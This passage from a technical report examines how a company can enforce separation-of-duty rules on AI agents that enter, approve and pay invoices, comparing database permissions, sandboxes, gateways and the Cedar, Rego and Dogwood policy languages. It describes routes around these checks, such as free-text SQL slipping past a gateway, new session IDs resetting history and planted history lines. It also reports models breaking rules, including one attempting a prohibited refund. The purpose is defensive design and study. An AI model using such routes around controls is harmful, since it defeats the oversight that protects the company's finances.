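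Row and column permissions in the database are more precise. A column permission can let an account correct an invoice's due date but not its status. A row rule can reject an approval when the approver is the person named in the invoice's `entered_by` column. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) presents a broader way to write such rules. The software rewrites each query so that the database checks the policy while running the query and keeps rows that violate it out of the table. For example, a policy can allow a purchase order to move from "Created" to "Approved" only after a manager has reviewed it, and can verify the review using a table of managers or an audit log.

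Summers and Wu found that the method added almost no running time on five database engines. It does not yet cover queries with negation or recursion. It also checks one query at a time, so a rule about earlier actions works only if the database has stored those actions. A company that bought its finance system may be unable to add rules to the vendor's tables.

Sandboxes, which limit the files, network addresses and other programs a process can use, are better suited to shell and code tools. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), SQL needs sandboxing less than a language like Python does, because SQL is more specialized and databases have their own access rights. In Commey's tests, a list of allowed commands let 66 of the 74 attacks succeed. Adding the kind of command sandbox that commercial agents use reduced this only to 56.

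A fixed sandbox can also block useful work. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, replayed three coding sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version. A single sandbox around the whole tool server blocked one of the three harmless versions and only one of the three harmful ones.

For separation of duty, sandboxes are most useful for blocking routes around the policy check. *Stop Means Stop* shows that the operating system can force all network traffic from a sandboxed tool through the check, although files and shared memory need separate rules. Once the sandbox allows a connection to the database, it can't distinguish an approval from any other update.

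Commey's full system checks the resolved object, which is the file or program that a request will actually affect, and confirms at the moment of use that the object is still the same one. This version let 2 of 74 attacks succeed and held another 14 for human review. It completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows, a substantial loss for anyone who wants an agent to work alone. Commey also found eight flaws in the system while building and testing it, seven of them new gaps between names and objects. For invoices, resolving the object means finding the rows that a request will change and who entered them. A gateway can do this for typed tools, but for free-text SQL only the database can do it reliably.

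Static analysis examines a tool's code without running it and lists the effects the tool could have. Adam and colleagues use it to summarize each tool, and the agent's host program compares that summary with the policy before each call. On its own, the analysis stopped all three harmful versions but also blocked a harmless one, because it could not predict which file a call would write to. They then put a small sandbox around each risky operation in the tool, with settings for each call, and used the analysis to confirm the sandboxes were in place. This combination got all six cases right.

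The test covered only three sessions, and the prototype only analyzes tools written in Rust. The analysis also cannot follow an effect into a shell command, a database or a web service. It could report that `run_sql` uses a database, but not that a particular query approves an invoice. The design evaluates policy in the user's own program and treats the user as trusted, so the company would have to move policy evaluation to where Dana cannot tamper with it.

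More evidence about a tool can increase false alarms. Ravindran and Deochake classified 16 tools, half of them malicious, with 88% accuracy using the tools' descriptions, system calls and behavior in test runs. When they added source-code analysis, they found more risks but also blocked more harmless tools with broad abilities.

Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool should have an effect contract, an explicit description of what it may read, send and change. Somebody has to keep the contract current, because a tool can start doing something new while its name and arguments stay the same. The gateway in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* records a fingerprint of each tool's description when someone approves the tool, but that fingerprint would not reveal a change in the tool's code.

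*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* considers it impractical to ask the user to approve every query instead, since the number of requests grows with the number of questions and steps. For R1 it would also be pointless, because the user giving the approval would be Dana.

### When A1 can enter invoices and run SQL

Suppose A1 has both `enter_invoice` and `run_sql`, and a separate SQL server runs the queries with write access to the finance database. A1 enters invoice 4711 for Dana, so the history contains (Dana, `enter_invoice`, 4711). A1 then sends the update shown above. The result depends on where the company checks R1:

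| Place of the check | What reaches it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | `run_sql` and the query text | R1 does not match, and the call proceeds |
| Gateway | The same, with Dana's identity | R1 does not match, and the call proceeds |
| Finance tool server | Nothing, because the SQL server handles the call | Nobody evaluates R1 |
| Operating system | A permitted connection to the database | The connection proceeds |
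| Database | A change of status on the row for 4711 | The database refuses if it has a rule for R1 and can identify Dana |

Only the database still enforces R1, and only if the company has set it up carefully. The query must not be able to change the identity that the database uses, so the SQL server could log in under Dana's own database account. That account must not have permission to change the `entered_by` column or write to the action history, because an agent that could write to the history could alter the evidence behind all four rules.

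Under R3, the gateway would still refuse to pay invoice 4711, because the invoice is above the 10,000-dollar limit and the SQL update added no approvals to the history. R3 would not stop payment of a 9,000-dollar invoice. The company could make `release_payment` require at least one independent approval in the history for any amount, but even this would fail if a nightly payment program paid every invoice marked "approved" without making a tool call.

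The easiest fix is to give `run_sql` a read-only account. The database then rejects the update for lack of permission, but A1 can still produce reports. Agents can then approve invoices only through `approve_invoice`, where the gateway applies R1. If the company needs agents to make changes with free-text SQL, it has to enforce R1 in the database.

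## Writing the rules in Cedar, Rego and Dogwood

Once every approval reaches the gateway as a call to `approve_invoice`, the company has to write R1 in a language that its policy engine can evaluate. Cedar, which AWS uses in its gateway product, and Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent (OPA) engine, are general access-control languages. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions about past tool calls. For duty rules, the languages differ mainly in how much the gateway must compute from the action history before it calls the policy engine.

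### Cedar

A Cedar policy set is a collection of rules. *AutoCedar* (2026), which describes AI agents that write Cedar policies, gives the form of a rule as

effect (principal, action, resource) [when φ1] [unless φ2]

The effect is `permit` or `forbid`. The scope, in parentheses, limits the rule to certain users, actions and objects. φ1 and φ2 are optional true-or-false tests on their attributes or on the context, a record of other facts sent with the request. A schema lists every type, attribute and action that the policies may mention. A validator checks the policies against the schema when someone writes them, so it would catch a misspelled `aprove_invoice`.

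Cedar's engine allows a call if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, regardless of their order. Cedar has no loops, and a policy can't read files or use the network. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* concludes that policies written by untrusted authors can safely run without a sandbox. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that because Cedar is stateless, developers often pair it with an entity store. The store holds the users, the invoices and their attributes.

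For R1, the gateway can look up who entered the invoice and put those people in a context field called `entered_by`:

```
permit (principal in Group::"approvers",
        action == Action::"approve_invoice",
        resource);

forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"approve_invoice",
        resource)
unless {
  context has entered_by &&
  !context.entered_by.isEmpty() &&
  !context.entered_by.contains(principal)
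};
```

The first rule lets members of the group `approvers` approve any invoice. The second rule doesn't restrict `principal` or `resource`, so it covers every user and every invoice. It forbids an approval unless three tests pass. The `has` line checks that the gateway supplied `entered_by`. The `isEmpty` line checks that the field contains at least one name, which protects against a missing history entry. The `contains` line checks that the caller is not one of the people named. When A2 tries to approve invoice 4711, `principal` is Dana and `entered_by` contains Dana, so the last test fails and the second rule forbids the approval.

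A shorter version would be `forbid ... when { context.entered_by.contains(principal) }`. But Cedar skips any rule that causes an error, as this one does if `entered_by` is missing. The permit would then let Dana approve her own invoice, unless the gateway also validates each request against the schema.

Cedar can also search the history itself for one exact entry. If the gateway sends the history as a set of records, this test is a direct translation of (p, a1, o) ∈ H:

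```
context.history.contains({party: principal,
                          action: "enter_invoice",
                          invoice: resource})
```

However, Cedar can't test whether anyone entered the invoice, because it would have to search the set for a record without knowing which party the record names.

### Rego

A Rego policy is a set of rules that define named values, and the gateway queries one of these values, such as `allow`. The rules can read the request, as `input`, and whatever administrators have loaded into OPA, as `data`. Both documents can have any structure. To evaluate a rule, OPA looks for values of the rule's variables that make every line true. When two lines share a variable, this works like a database join, which matches rows from two tables. If several rules are named `allow`, then `allow` is true when any one of them succeeds. Rego is based on the database query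 language Datalog but does not permit recursion.

OPA doesn't record past calls on its own. In this version of R1, the gateway sends the history in `input` as a list of entries:

```
package payments

default allow := false

entered_by contains e.party if {
    some e in input.history
    e.action == "enter_invoice"
    e.invoice == input.resource.id
}

allow if {
    input.action.name == "approve_invoice"
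    caller := input.subject.id
    count(entered_by) > 0
    not caller in entered_by
}
```

The `package` line names the policy, and the `default` line makes the answer `false` when no `allow` rule succeeds. The next rule builds the set `entered_by`. Its `some` line goes through the history entry by entry, the two lines below keep only entries in which somebody entered this invoice, and the rule's first line adds the party from each of them to the set. In the `allow` rule, the first line limits the rule to approvals. The second names the caller, and the rule fails if the request doesn't identify one. The third line refuses the call if the history doesn't show who entered the invoice, and the last line applies R1.

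The gateway no longer has to work out who entered the invoice, although it must still send every relevant entry. But Rego has no built-in equivalent of Cedar's `forbid`. If a colleague later adds another `allow` rule that lets managers approve anything, a manager could approve an invoice she entered herself. Developers can get Cedar's behavior by putting prohibitions in a separate `deny` rule and having the gateway query a final rule that requires `allow` and no `deny`.

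### Dogwood

Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Dogwood adds a `when temporal` block for conditions that are tested against recorded events. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds of event in AgentCore, the AWS service that supports the language. A tool call produces a `request` event when the policies authorize it, a `response` event with the tool's output when it succeeds, and an `error` event when a policy denies it or the tool fails.

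According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the core of the language is a subset of metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). "Temporal" means that formulas can refer to earlier events, "metric" that they can set time limits, and "first-order" that they can use variables for things like people and invoices. The logic evaluates a formula at a position i in a sequence of events, where τi is the time of event i. Its two main operators for looking back over a window of length w have these standard definitions:

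- Happened within: ⧫w φ is true at i if φ is true at some j ≤ i with τi − τj ≤ w.
- Has held since: φ Sw ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some j ≤ i with τi − τj ≤ w, and φ is true at every k with j < k ≤ i.

The first is a special case of the second, because ⧫w φ means the same as (true Sw φ). Dogwood also has aggregates, which count or add up the values that satisfy a formula:

| Operator | Result | Invoice example |
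|---|---|---|
| Happened within (`formerly within`) | True if a matching event occurred in the window | Dana entered invoice 4711 |
| Has held since (`since within`) | True if a matching event occurred in the window and a condition has held ever since | Nobody has edited 4711 since Lee approved it |
| Count | Number of matching events | Approvals of 4711 |
| Count of distinct values | Number of different values in a field of those events | People who approved 4711 |
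| Sum | Total of a field in those events | Dollars that Dana's agents have paid out in the past day |

Following AWS's syntax, R1 takes two rules:

```
permit (principal,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"Finance___approve_invoice",
        resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ID>")
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"Finance___enter_invoice"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
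      output.invoice_id: context.input.invoice_id }
};

forbid (principal,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"Finance___approve_invoice",
        resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ID>")
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"Finance___enter_invoice"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      eventPrincipal: principal,
      output.invoice_id: context.input.invoice_id }
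};
```

The first three lines of each rule limit it to approvals through the company's gateway. In AgentCore, the resource is the gateway, and the invoice number is an input in the context. `formerly within 24h` looks for an event in the past day. The next line matches only a `response` event from `enter_invoice`, because the invoice number is in the tool's result. AWS requires the `eventResource` line in every such condition. The `output.invoice_id` line checks that the invoice number the finance system returned in that event equals the one in the current call.

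The first rule therefore permits an approval only if somebody entered the invoice. The second adds an `eventPrincipal` line, so it applies only if the caller is the person who entered the invoice. It works for A1 and A2 as long as both present Dana as the principal. The company also needs an ordinary permit for `enter_invoice`, since a denied call never produces a `response` event.

Cedar still makes the final decision. Before it does, the interpreter evaluates the temporal block against the event history and puts the answer in a Cedar context field, as InfoQ explains. If the field had the name `caller_entered_invoice`, the second rule would become

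```
forbid (principal, action == ..., resource == ...)
when { context.caller_entered_invoice };
```

When A2 calls `approve_invoice` on 4711, the interpreter finds Dana's entry and sets the field to true, so Cedar forbids the call. A gateway using plain Cedar has to do a similar lookup in its own code. Dogwood defines the lookup in the policy, where an auditor can read it, but Cedar's automated analysis doesn't support policies with temporal conditions.

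AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that a condition checking for requests for an action also counts the request being evaluated. If the company wants to stop anyone from approving the same invoice twice, a `forbid` rule that looks for an earlier `approve_invoice::request` would match the current request and block every approval. The rule has to look for a `response` event instead, because the current call hasn't produced one yet.

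Errors in temporal conditions can be hard to notice. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) includes a rule meant to stop an agent from trading in a portfolio other than the one it looked up. The rule compares the profile number passed to the lookup but never checks the portfolio number the lookup returned. Another rule, meant to cap trades at 60,000 dollars per session, adds up a field from price lookups instead of trades. A company should test each rule with sequences of calls that the rule ought to refuse.

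AgentCore allows 25 temporal policies per engine, three temporal operators per policy and windows of up to 24 hours. That window is too short for R1, because the first rule would block approval of any invoice more than a day after its entry. The open-source version has no such quotas, but *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes it as a reference interpreter not meant for production use. AWS has since introduced a Dogwood Local Engine.

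### Which language can state which rule

The table shows which of the company's four rules each language can state unaided and what the gateway has to supply for the others:

| Rule | Cedar | Rego | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Needs the list of people who entered the invoice | Can state it from the history | Can state it unaided |
| R2 | Needs the invoice's vendor and the people who created that vendor | Can state it from the history and the invoice record | Can state it unaided if the history includes the creation of the vendor and the entry of the invoice |
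| R3 | Cannot count approvers; needs the number from outside | Can state it from the history and the invoice record | Can state it with a count of distinct values; AgentCore's `count` cannot |
| R4 | Needs a list of the caller's interests | Needs a register of interests | Needs a list of the caller's interests |

In Dogwood's underlying logic, R2 uses a variable v for the vendor. It denies party p the payment of invoice i if

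∃v: ⧫ enter(i, v) ∧ ⧫ create(p, v)

That is, somebody entered invoice i for a vendor that p created. Rego gets the same result with a join.

R3 is the hardest because it has to count different people. In Rego it can build on the `entered_by` set from R1:

```
approvers contains e.party if {
    some e in input.history
    e.action == "approve_invoice"
    e.invoice == input.resource.id
    not e.party in entered_by
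}

r3_ok if input.invoice.amount <= 10000

r3_ok if {
    count(entered_by) > 0
    count(approvers) >= 2
}
```

A set contains each value only once, so if Lee approves invoice 4711 twice, `approvers` still has one member and `r3_ok` doesn't hold. The rule that permits `release_payment` must require `r3_ok` as well as the check for R2.

Cedar can test whether a set is empty or contains a given person, but it can't find the set's size. The gateway could count the independent approvers and send the number for Cedar to compare with 2. Alternatively, the gateway could send two approvers in separate fields for Cedar to compare with each other and with `entered_by`. If Lee has approved twice, however, the gateway must avoid putting him in both fields. Either way, the gateway's code implements part of R3, and neither Cedar's validator nor someone reading the policies would catch a mistake there.

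AWS warns that AgentCore's `count` counts events and can't enforce approval by several different parties. Two approvals by Lee would satisfy a rule that requires two. InfoQ lists the operator `count_distinct_within` in the open-source language, which counts distinct values. A rule that uses this operator would also have to exclude whoever entered the invoice. R1 already excludes that person if it applies to every approval, except when someone approves an invoice and then edits the amount.

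The underlying logic can express R3 without counting:

∃p1, p2: p1 ≠ p2 ∧ ⧫ approve(p1, i) ∧ ⧫ approve(p2, i) ∧ ¬⧫ enter(p1, i) ∧ ¬⧫ enter(p2, i)

This takes four temporal operators, one more than AgentCore allows in a policy. But even a shorter formula would fail there, because AWS keeps a separate history for each combination of session and user. When Dana's agent asks to release the payment, her history doesn't include Lee's approval. The permit in R1 has the same problem, since Lee's history doesn't show that Dana entered the invoice. On AgentCore, a company would have to get these facts from another source.

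All three languages can apply R4 easily once the gateway supplies the caller's interests.

Other agent policy languages handle history differently. *LEANGUARD* (2026) lets policies limit a condition to events that share a principal, conversation or resource, so "the last time the agent read this order" can't match an event about another order. If data such as an amount is missing or malformed, evaluation fails and the engine refuses the call, which would avoid Cedar's problem with skipped rules.

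*Sapien* (2026) describes the permitted sequences of tool calls with regular expressions, patterns more commonly used to search text. A call goes ahead only if the calls so far, plus the new one, form the beginning of a permitted sequence. This suits a task with a fixed procedure but is less convenient for R1, because the rule's author has to describe everything Dana's agents may do with many invoices at once to exclude one pair of steps. Sapien does have variables that carry a value, such as an invoice number, from one call to the next, and an operator for interleaved sequences.

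### Agent-C: checking a call while the model writes it

A policy engine at a gateway checks each tool call after the model has written it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that instead checks calls while the model is generating them. Agent-C has its own language for rules about the order of calls. One rule for a shop's customer service agent requires a successful customer lookup before the agent opens an order, and the order must belong to that customer.

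Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic. As the model writes a function name and its arguments, a solver (a program that checks whether logical formulas can be true) tests whether the call would break a rule given the earlier calls. If it would, Agent-C has the model generate that part again, with a penalty on the rejected text, until the call complies or Agent-C reaches a retry limit. Commercial providers don't expose all the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C resamples in larger pieces.

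The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. With Agent-C, every model they tested complied with the rules in all cases. Without any guardrail, the open-weight models averaged 37.79%. AgentSpec, a rule-based guardrail, raised this to 82.27%, and DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as the judge, raised it to 73.8%. The results for two leading commercial models of late 2025 were:

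| Model | Compliance without Agent-C | Compliance with Agent-C | Tasks completed without Agent-C | Tasks completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Full compliance is expected, because Agent-C doesn't let a call through until it satisfies the rules. A correct gateway could achieve the same. The increase in completed tasks is more interesting, since a strict check might easily have made the agents less useful. But a task counted as completed only if the agent followed the rules, so some of the increase may come from tasks that the unrestricted agents finished but that weren't counted because they broke the rules.

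Agent-C can query the current state of the tools as well as past calls. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a different account from the one used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though the prompt prohibited it, but Agent-C looked up the original payment method and blocked it. Agent-C could apply R1 by looking up who entered an invoice. Like a hook, however, the check runs inside the agent's own program, so the company would still need to enforce R1 at the gateway. The gateway would probably have fewer calls to refuse.

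### How many policies needed the history

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested MFOTL policies on recorded agent runs, without running any agents. They converted the records into sequences of events and passed them to MonPoly, a program that checks such sequences against MFOTL formulas. Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. Another 483 came from STAC, a collection of attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one.

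The study's five general policies each require approval before a certain type of action: deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out or changing the settings of a device. The policy for deletions and other destructive actions is

□∀a. (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

which means that at every point, any destructive action must have an earlier approval. Together, the five policies flagged 347 of the 483 STAC attacks (71.8%) and 1,354 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), which is far too many for automatic blocking.

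In practice, these policies' decisions hardly depended on history, although the policies look as if they do. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, because the user gives one instruction at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. Only 6 of the STAC attacks contained one. The policies therefore flagged nearly every risky action, and Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of keywords would have given the same results.

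Two further policies did need the history. The first flags a transfer if the payee has not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. In the banking tests, it flagged 24.0% of harmless runs, compared with 44.0% for the general policy on moving money, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The second flags an email to someone who has not appeared in the user's contacts. It reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. These false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless office runs. But when the researchers pooled the harmless runs of all the models, the payee policy removed 75 false alarms in 700 banking runs and added none.

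Only two of the seven policies tested on AgentDojo needed history. The recorded attacks had no timestamps, so the researchers could not use them to test policies with time limits. They wrote their own logs to test three of these policies instead. One required consent less than 24 hours old before an agent sent data out. MonPoly accepted the action 12 hours after consent and flagged it at 48 hours. This shows that the logic works as intended, but not how often such a policy would catch an attack.

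These results don't mean that R1 could do without a history, because none of the study's policies compared the people behind two steps.

The policies also depended on classifying each call correctly. The researchers first identified approvals by keywords in tool names. One keyword, "ack" for "acknowledge", also matched the "slack" in `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack`. All 595 calls to these tools therefore counted as approvals, and each suppressed every later alarm in its run. Correcting the keyword raised detection in the Slack tests from 40.3% to 63.9%. The same kind of error in a rule that requires two approvals could release a payment nobody had approved.

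The history can also be false. When the researchers planted one line that made an attacker look like an existing payee, the payee policy missed 94% of the attacks it had previously caught. Accepting a payee only from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made defeated this trick without reducing detection.

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for agent records, including the time, actor, action, object, session and approval number. H already contains the actor, action and object, and a version of R1 with a time window also needs the time.

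## Giving the engine a record of past actions

R1 works only if the policy engine learns who entered the invoice. The company can store that fact on the invoice itself, have the gateway summarize past actions in each request, load records into the engine ahead of time, or use a service that keeps its own log of events. These sources differ in how easily an agent could influence them and in how much of the past they cover:

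| Source of history | Who writes it | How an agent could influence it | How long it lasts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute on the invoice, such as `entered_by` | The finance system | Through a tool that can edit the field | As long as the invoice record | Every agent, user and program that changes invoices in the finance system |
| Summary in the request context | The gateway or a service beside it | Through any text from the agent that goes into the summary | One request | Whatever the gateway can look up |
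| Data loaded into the engine | A synchronization job | Through the systems the job reads | Until the next load | Every system the job reads |
| Stateful service with an event log | The service, as calls pass through it | Through the choice of session, if the caller makes it | As long as the service keeps events | Calls through the service, sometimes for one user only |

An attribute on the invoice is a simple form of Nash and Poland's label. It covers invoices that Dana typed into the finance system by hand, which don't pass through an agent gateway. The attribute should list everyone who has entered or changed the invoice, and names should never be removed. A "last modified by" field is not enough, because if Dana enters invoice 4711 and Lee then corrects the due date, the field names only Lee, so Dana can approve the invoice. Attributes also hold only what the system's designers decided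 to store, which would not normally include earlier attempts that the gateway refused or how much money Dana's agents have paid out today.

A summary can combine facts from several systems, such as the invoice's author from the finance system and the vendor's creator from SAP, but it is only as reliable as the code that produces it. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking layer that reduces an agent's history to a fixed set of fields before it evaluates any policy. Some fields come straight from system state, such as whether the user still has to give an approval. For others, a language model reads the text and picks a value from a short list, for example to classify where an argument came from. Asking the model only small questions limits its mistakes, but the policy engine still treats a wrong answer as fact.

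ActGov also treats the user's instructions as trusted, because it defends against outsiders who plant text in tool results. Checks of R1 can't rely on those instructions, because Dana could write "Lee entered this invoice" in her prompt, and a model's summary of the conversation might repeat the claim. For R1, the gateway should use only facts it can compute from stored records.

Loading data into the engine saves a lookup on every call, but the data goes out of date between loads. Suppose the loading job runs every five minutes. If A1 enters invoice 4711 at 10:01 and A2 tries to approve it at 10:03, the engine has no author for the invoice, so the safeguard in R1 refuses the call. But if Lee entered the invoice last week and A1 raises the amount at 10:01, the engine still has Lee as the only author at 10:03 and lets A2 approve Dana's change. Loading works better for facts that rarely change,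 such as who created a vendor three years ago.

With a stateful service, the gateway's developers don't have to write lookups, but somebody has to run a trustworthy log. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's developers expect whoever runs it to provide trusted timestamps, authenticated events, consistent names for fields and actions, durable storage, logged decisions and strict separation between customers. The operator also needs a retention policy, because tool calls contain sensitive data. Deleting old entries conflicts with R2, which may need entries from years ago. One compromise is to keep only the party, action, object and time for the long term and delete the other arguments sooner.

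### Policy sessions in AgentCore

AgentCore provides an event log as a managed service and divides it into policy sessions. A policy session is the group of calls whose events a temporal condition can check. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes how a session starts, continues and ends.

When Dana opens a chat with an agent, the company's application generates a session ID, preferably a long random one, and sends it in a header with her first request. If the policy engine contains a temporal policy, the gateway rejects any request without an ID. According to the documentation, the gateway does not generate a missing ID, although AWS wrote in its August 2026 blog post that it would.

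The gateway then ties the session to the caller's authenticated identity. If Lee's application sent the same ID, Lee would still get a separate session and history. On a gateway without authentication, everyone who sends the same ID shares one history. AWS describes temporal policies on such a gateway as advisory only.

Dana's request passes through the gateway to A1, which runs on AWS's hosting service, AgentCore Runtime. When A1 calls a tool, the call goes back through the gateway, which must link it to Dana's session. The gateway therefore issues a signed token that contains the session ID and Dana's identity. Runtime exchanges this token for a new one containing the same information and attaches it to the tool call. The agent can't read or alter the token, which expires after 15 minutes. This process works only within one AWS account and region. If the company puts its own software between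 the AWS components, AWS requires that software to forward the token.

A1 now calls `enter_invoice`, and the service records the call's request and response events in the session. Every event, including an error event, contains the caller and the arguments. AWS's published event schema requires a past event to have the same session ID as the current request, so a policy can't refer to events from another session.

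When a later call arrives, the engine searches the session's events from the last 24 hours. Nobody can close a session explicitly, and it expires only after 24 hours without activity. A busy session can therefore last for days, but the engine doesn't search events more than 24 hours old.

Administrators can also end sessions without meaning to. If they add or update a temporal policy, AWS invalidates all active temporal policy sessions on that engine, because the recorded events may no longer match the rules. The next request with an old session ID fails with an HTTP 409 error, and the application has to start a new session with an empty history. A company that introduced R1 first and R2 a week later would therefore erase the history recorded for R1.

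### Testing R1 from Monday to Wednesday

On AgentCore, the two Dogwood rules for R1 refuse every approval because each authenticated user has a separate history. If the first rule finds the invoice's entry in the caller's history, the caller must have entered it, so the second rule forbids the approval.

To make approvals possible, the company could replace the first rule with an ordinary permit for its approvers and rely on the `forbid` rule, which looks for an entry by the caller. Suppose A1 enters invoice 4711 for Dana at ten o'clock on Monday. Each row below is a separate attempt to approve it:

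| Attempt | `forbid` rule with session history | Check of `entered_by` on the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's agent, same session, within the hour | Refused | Refused |
| Dana's agent, on Wednesday | Approved | Refused |
| Dana's agent, within the hour, new session ID | Approved | Refused |
| Dana's agent, after a temporal policy update | HTTP 409, then approved in a new session | Refused |
| Lee's agent, at any time | Approved | Approved |

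By Wednesday the entry is two days old. The session has expired unless Dana's agents kept it active with further calls, and even then the entry is outside the 24-hour window. Either way, the engine finds no entry and permits the approval.

With a new session ID, the approval succeeds even a few minutes after the entry, because the engine searches an empty history. AWS recommends a new session for each conversation, so this happens whenever Dana enters an invoice in one chat and approves it in another, even if she isn't trying to evade the rule.

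The first attempt after the policy update fails with a 409 error unrelated to R1. The application starts a new session, as the documentation instructs, and the second attempt succeeds. If the application retries automatically, Dana may never notice the error.

AWS warns that new sessions can defeat a policy that limits an agent to three transfers in five minutes. Anyone who wants to exceed the limit can reset the count by choosing a new session ID. R1 has the same weakness. The signed token stops the agent from switching sessions partway through a task, but R1 is meant to restrain Dana, and she can start a new session by opening a new chat.

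The company could instead give each user one fixed session ID, such as a scrambled form of the user's account number. AWS suggests this for limits that apply across conversations. If software outside Dana's control sets the ID, all her agents share one history, so the approval under a new ID no longer succeeds. The Wednesday attempt and the attempt after a policy update still succeed. A shared session could also slow the agents down, since AWS allows only one authorization request at a time in each session.

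Policy sessions are more useful for rules that require an earlier step within the same task. For example, a rule might permit an approval only if the agent has read the invoice in the past five minutes. If the session's history is lost, the engine refuses the approval, and the agent only has to read the invoice again. Such `permit` rules therefore fail safely, but R1 requires a `forbid` rule that checks for an earlier event, and if the history is lost, that rule no longer blocks the action.

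### Storing the answer on the invoice

When the record is kept as an attribute, the finance system writes Dana's name into `entered_by` as it creates invoice 4711 on Monday. When A2 calls `approve_invoice` on Wednesday, trusted code reads the invoice and passes the names in `entered_by` to the Cedar version of R1. Dana is among them, so the engine refuses the call. The lookup depends only on the invoice number, so a new session ID or a policy update doesn't affect it.

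The agent must not supply the list itself, so `entered_by` can't be an argument of `approve_invoice`. On AgentCore, the company could put the check in the server behind `approve_invoice`. That server can read the invoice and refuse the approval before changing anything, but it must receive Dana's identity with the call to compare it with the list.

The finance system must also record the right name. Suppose Dana's agent entered the invoice in the purchasing portal as P-883 and an import program copied it into the finance system. If the program doesn't copy Dana's name, the finance system may list the program's account as the author. Because the list isn't empty, it passes R1's safeguard, and Dana can approve the invoice. The company should either make the import program copy the original author or refuse approval when the list contains only program accounts.

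The other history rules can use attributes too. For R2, the finance system stores `created_by` on each vendor. For R3, it stores a list of approvers on each invoice, and `release_payment` checks that the list includes two different people who aren't in `entered_by`. The system should clear the approvals when someone changes the amount or payee, much as Nash and Poland cleared a slot in their label. Otherwise two people could approve a payment of 11,000 dollars and A1 could then raise it to 18,000 before it is released.

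The company may still want an event log for rules that no attribute supports, such as a daily limit on the total that Dana's agents can pay out. The log has to cover all of Dana's sessions, or starting a new session would reset the limit. It can if the company's own gateway writes the log and indexes it by accountable party and object.

### When the agent lacks the facts

Telling A2 in its prompt never to approve an invoice that Dana entered may not be enough, because A2 may have no way to tell who entered it, particularly if A1 did so in another conversation. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, studied how agents behave when a rule depends on facts they can't see.

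Wu and Gong, who work at the workplace software company Atlassian, wrote 120 test cases about office email and file sharing. In 60 cases, doing what the user asked would break a company policy, and in the other 60 a similar request was harmless. The users had no bad intentions, and the tools returned ordinary business data without labels such as "confidential". In one case, a user asks the agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files is a staffing document that the personnel department has put there temporarily. Only the department's own staff and managers may see it, but the file's name doesn't show this.

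Other cases depended on what the agent had done earlier. For example, a user asks an agent to read a document meant for partners and an internal financial report, then email a summary of both to an outside partner. Reading either document is harmless, but sending the summary leaks information from the internal report.

The researchers ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on all the cases and reviewed the 600 runs by hand. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases, or 90% to 98%. Each also committed 2 to 8 violations in the 60 cases designed to be safe. The system prompt included instructions to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the violation rates. A more cautious prompt might have led the models to ask before sharing a file, but it would not have specified who was allowed to see it.

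Wu and Gong then added general company rules to the prompt but still withheld the facts about particular files and people. Violations in the risky cases fell from 286 of 300 (95.3%) to 122 of 300 (40.7%). The effect varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke the policy in 25% of these cases, and GPT-5.4 nano did so in 85%. Written rules helped most models considerably, but the remaining violation rate is far too high for a payment control.

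Next, the researchers compared two outside checks on the original runs, which contained 304 violations. The first, a simple filter that searched visible content for things like dollar amounts and the word "salary", caught 122. The second, Sentinel, modeled the organization's state as a graph of 30 contacts, 40 documents, 3 projects and 4 groups, with facts such as who may see each document and which contacts are still active.

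Before an agent sends, shares or deletes anything, Sentinel applies the resulting change to a temporary copy of the graph and tests the copy against seven rules. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. Sentinel lets agents read files freely but records which ones they read, so it can detect the leak in the combined summary.

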